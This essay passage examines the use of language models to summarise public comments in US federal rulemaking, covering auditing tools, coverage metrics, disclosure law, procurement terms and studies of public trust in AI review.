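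Minority views need their own section of the summary when they would otherwise compete with common views for space. A point should qualify if it could change the decision, however few people made it. This is close to the legal test for whether an agency must answer a comment. A retired air traffic controller's warning about night staffing, for example, would qualify. Proportional selection would be a poor substitute because it doesn't guarantee that very small groups are represented.

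Mahajan had a language model check how the Canadian education summary handled disagreement between three pairs of very different groups. The summary acknowledged both sides in two cases. In the third, it presented the case for workforce skills and omitted the critics of educational technology. A section for minority or disputed views would have made that omission easier for the ministry's staff to notice. Calling a view "minority" could mislead readers, however, because a view that is rare in a docket may be common among people who didn't comment.

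### Auditing and correcting the draft

Mahajan released an open-source tool, the Co-creation Provenance Lab, with the Canadian audit. Officials can use it to check a draft summary before they publish it. After an official uploads the responses and the summary, the Lab calculates each response's coverage, shows which groups and concepts the summary has left out, and links each claim in the summary to the closest responses. The official can then revise the text and run the audit again to see what changed. The Lab can also export a certificate with the results and create pages where people can check whether the summary represents what they submitted.

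Some coverage measures could mislead an official who treats them as targets. For example, the cutoff for exclusion moves with average coverage, so the official should keep the first draft's cutoff when scoring later drafts.

The Lab also tracks the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same coverage. If one person's coverage is 0.3 and another's is 0.7, the Gini is 0.2. If a revision lowers the second person's coverage to 0.5 and leaves the first person's unchanged, the Gini falls to 0.125, which looks like progress although neither person's coverage has risen.

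Mahajan treats low coverage as a reason to investigate, not as proof that the summary excluded someone. The Lab relies on coverage, so it is more likely to detect the flower importer's missing view than Ruth's weakened one. A trial could establish whether officials who use the Lab write better summaries than those who spend the same time rereading comments.

*Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* sets a stricter condition, that agencies should not use a language model's output if checking it would take as much effort as doing the work without AI. Comment summaries may fail that test, since a full check could mean reading the whole docket. The essay suggests two checks that take less work. An agency could run the model on past dockets and compare the results with its own earlier analysis, or compare a new summary with a sample of comments that staff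 have independently judged significant. The essay also recommends prompting the model more than once, since differences between the answers can reveal uncertainty. But if the model softens every letter in the same way, repeated answers will agree and falsely reassure the official.

Commenters can catch errors that these checks miss. The regulator could publish the draft summary for two weeks and ask people whether it leaves out or understates what they wrote. The best evidence for this comes from the Habermas Machine, whose group statements gave more weight to minority opinions after participants criticised the first version. Those groups typically had five members, though, and on a large docket organised groups would probably send most of the objections. The regulator should therefore also contact a random sample of commenters and those whose comments the draft covers least. It should publish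 each correction with a reason, so that a lobby can't quietly obtain more favourable wording. These steps add weeks, which may be too long for an urgent rule.

### The rulemaking record and disclosure

US law requires few of these safeguards. Jones and Ünel, in *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?*, conclude that the Act doesn't prohibit agencies from using AI to gather and synthesise information. If an agency supports its final rule with evidence, responds to significant comments and explains its reasoning coherently, they think a court is unlikely to examine how it used AI, unless something else suggests that it relied on AI too much. They add that a judge who already doubts the agency's reasons might be swayed by learning that AI helped produce them.

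A court is therefore more likely to notice a missing argument than an understated one. If the agency never answers the controller's point about staffing, an opponent can show the court the unanswered comment. But if the agency answers Ruth under "noise", it may have met its legal duty while badly understating her case. A summary is also hard to repair later because agencies are usually stuck with the reasoning and record they publish with the final rule, as Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Trump Administration Using AI to Speed Up Deregulatory Effort After Loper Bright* points out.

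The comments go into the docket, but it is less clear whether the prompts and draft summaries must too. According to Ascher's *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking*, agencies have long had to disclose the "critical factual material" behind a proposed rule and explain the assumptions of any computer model they use. Ascher concedes that these duties may not cover every use of AI. Comment summaries are a difficult case because they come after the proposal and describe the public's reaction to it rather than the evidence for it.

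Ascher's organisation, Governing for Impact, used a public comment to ask the Office of Personnel Management which AI product it had used on a proposed rule, what the prompts and outputs were, and how staff had checked the results. Ascher argues that an agency probably has to give a reasoned response to a comment that makes a legal or policy case for disclosure. The prompts and outputs would be especially useful in checking for lost intensity, because an outsider could see whether the agency had asked only for common themes and could compare the model's draft with the final text.

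Agencies have to publish inventories of their AI uses, but these don't show what happened to a particular docket. The Environmental Protection Agency has told the public that it may use AI to help read and respond to comments on "certain rulemakings" (Chemnick, 2025, *How EPA could use AI in the endangerment repeal*), but commenters can't learn from that notice whether a person will read their letters.

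Student Defense, a legal organisation that promotes students' rights, sued the Education Department for records on whether and how it uses AI to analyse public comments (Student Defense, 2025). In June 2026 it announced further lawsuits over five unanswered requests, two of them about AI in rulemaking (Student Defense, 2026). These suits may force the department to release records, but they don't challenge an agency's right to rely on an AI summary.

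The legal question still appears to be open. Jensen wrote in 2025 that AI review of comments had not undergone legal scrutiny. In August 2026, former federal officials warned that courts might overturn rules made with AI, according to a Bloomberg report excerpted by SEJ. Skerry wants clearer obligations, including disclosure of when and how agencies use AI, testing before use, a complaints procedure, and public reports comparing AI systems with human alternatives, which would provide the evidence that is now hardest to find.

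### Procurement rules and White House guidance

An agency can also demand safeguards when it buys the software, but the usual purchasing process makes this hard. Notice & Comment's *FAR from the APA* explains that agencies buy most AI under Part 12 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, on much the same terms as any other commercial customer. The agency can ask for training data, model weights or audit logs, but the seller doesn't have to provide them if other customers don't get them. The article recommends Part 15, which takes longer but lets the two sides negotiate tailored terms.

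Guidance from the White House Office of Management and Budget affects AI suppliers only if agencies write it into their contracts. Under M-24-18, a Biden-era memorandum, agencies had to require transparency documents from suppliers in some circumstances. The Trump administration replaced it with M-25-22, which focuses on privacy, government data and American-made AI. In March 2026 the General Services Administration proposed contract terms that would bind suppliers directly, on matters such as data control and ideological bias. The technology industry objected that the terms were vague and threatened intellectual property.

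A separate OMB memorandum from April 2025, M-25-21, covers how agencies use AI. Skerry criticises it for pushing agencies to adopt AI quickly. The memorandum sets minimum practices, such as testing before use, for "high-impact" AI, but a tool that only summarises comments for staff may not count as high-impact.

Testing a model on mild and strong versions of the same docket would show whether it softens letters, and it requires no access to the model's internals. The article on procurement makes a good case for more disclosure, but training data would reveal little about this problem. The most important contract terms for this purpose are modest: the right to publish test results, a log of prompts and outputs, and notice when the supplier changes the model, because earlier results may no longer apply.

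A security certificate does not replace such a test. FedRAMP, the federal programme that certifies cloud services, checks whether a product is secure. A certified product can protect the docket from hackers and still produce summaries that preserve less of a street vendor's comment than of a financial analyst's.

### How the public reacts to AI review

Agencies might adopt safeguards voluntarily if doing so increased people's trust in the process, but the evidence is mixed. In the second experiment by Andreu Perez and colleagues, 250 Americans read a proposed gun rule and some comments on it. The researchers told them that staff, AI or both would review and filter the comments. The choice of reviewer by itself made no significant difference to participants' trust in the agency, their view of the rule's legitimacy, their intention to comment, or their sense that the public and the agency could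 influence each other.

With 81 to 87 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of less than about 0.4 points on the five-point trust scale. The researchers also divided participants by engagement and by whether they saw duplicate comments. This made 18 combinations with about 14 people in each, fewer than the minimum of 20 in the guideline they cite.

Jensen, one of the researchers, describes what seems to be the same experiment more favourably, reporting that AI and an employee together produced the most trust. The published analysis doesn't support that as a general finding. In two other experiments, about immigration and transgender rights, agencies earned the most trust when employees evaluated the comments. Surprisingly, people who trusted both machines and other people favoured employees the most.

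Participants in the gun-rule study reacted to a description of AI filtering, not to a summary of their own comments, so their answers can't show how Ruth would feel if she found her letter under "noise". Trust is also a poor measure of accuracy, since people may trust a human reader who makes every letter sound milder than it is.

### Safeguards compared with tired human readers

Defenders of AI can fairly reply that the human reading it would replace is often not careful. Jones and Ünel note that agencies frequently hire contractors to read and summarise comments, so officials relied on other people's summaries long before language models. One of Erickson's interviewees described being "worn down after 1.3 million comments". At one minute each, reading that many would take one person nearly 11 years of full-time work. Another interviewee said there was not enough time to do the comments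 justice, and believed AI made much better work possible.

Other staff disagreed. One did not want to give up human contact with people's concerns to save time. Interviewees also worried that checking the AI's output would take up the hours the AI saved, and that managers would expect more work instead of better work. A safeguard that flags letters for staff to read would not protect anyone unless staff had time to read them.

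Agencies should therefore compare an AI summary and its safeguards, on cost as well as quality, with the summary they would otherwise get. If a contractor would have read a sample of 200 comments, a model that reads all 20,000 and sends 2,000 to staff may protect minority views better, even if it makes frequent mistakes. An agency that rejects the model because it is imperfect could be left with the contractor's sample.

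But the variety of mistakes matters as well as average accuracy, and people's mistakes may be more varied than a model's. Suppose ten readers each handle one of the ten letters like Ruth's, and each has a 20% chance of overlooking the hardship. If their mistakes are independent, they will notice it in about eight letters, and the chance of missing it in all ten is roughly one in ten million. A single model might also miss 20% of hardships, but by failing to recognise one kind of hardship in five. Because the ten letters describe the same kind, the model would have a 20% chance of missing the hardship in all of them.
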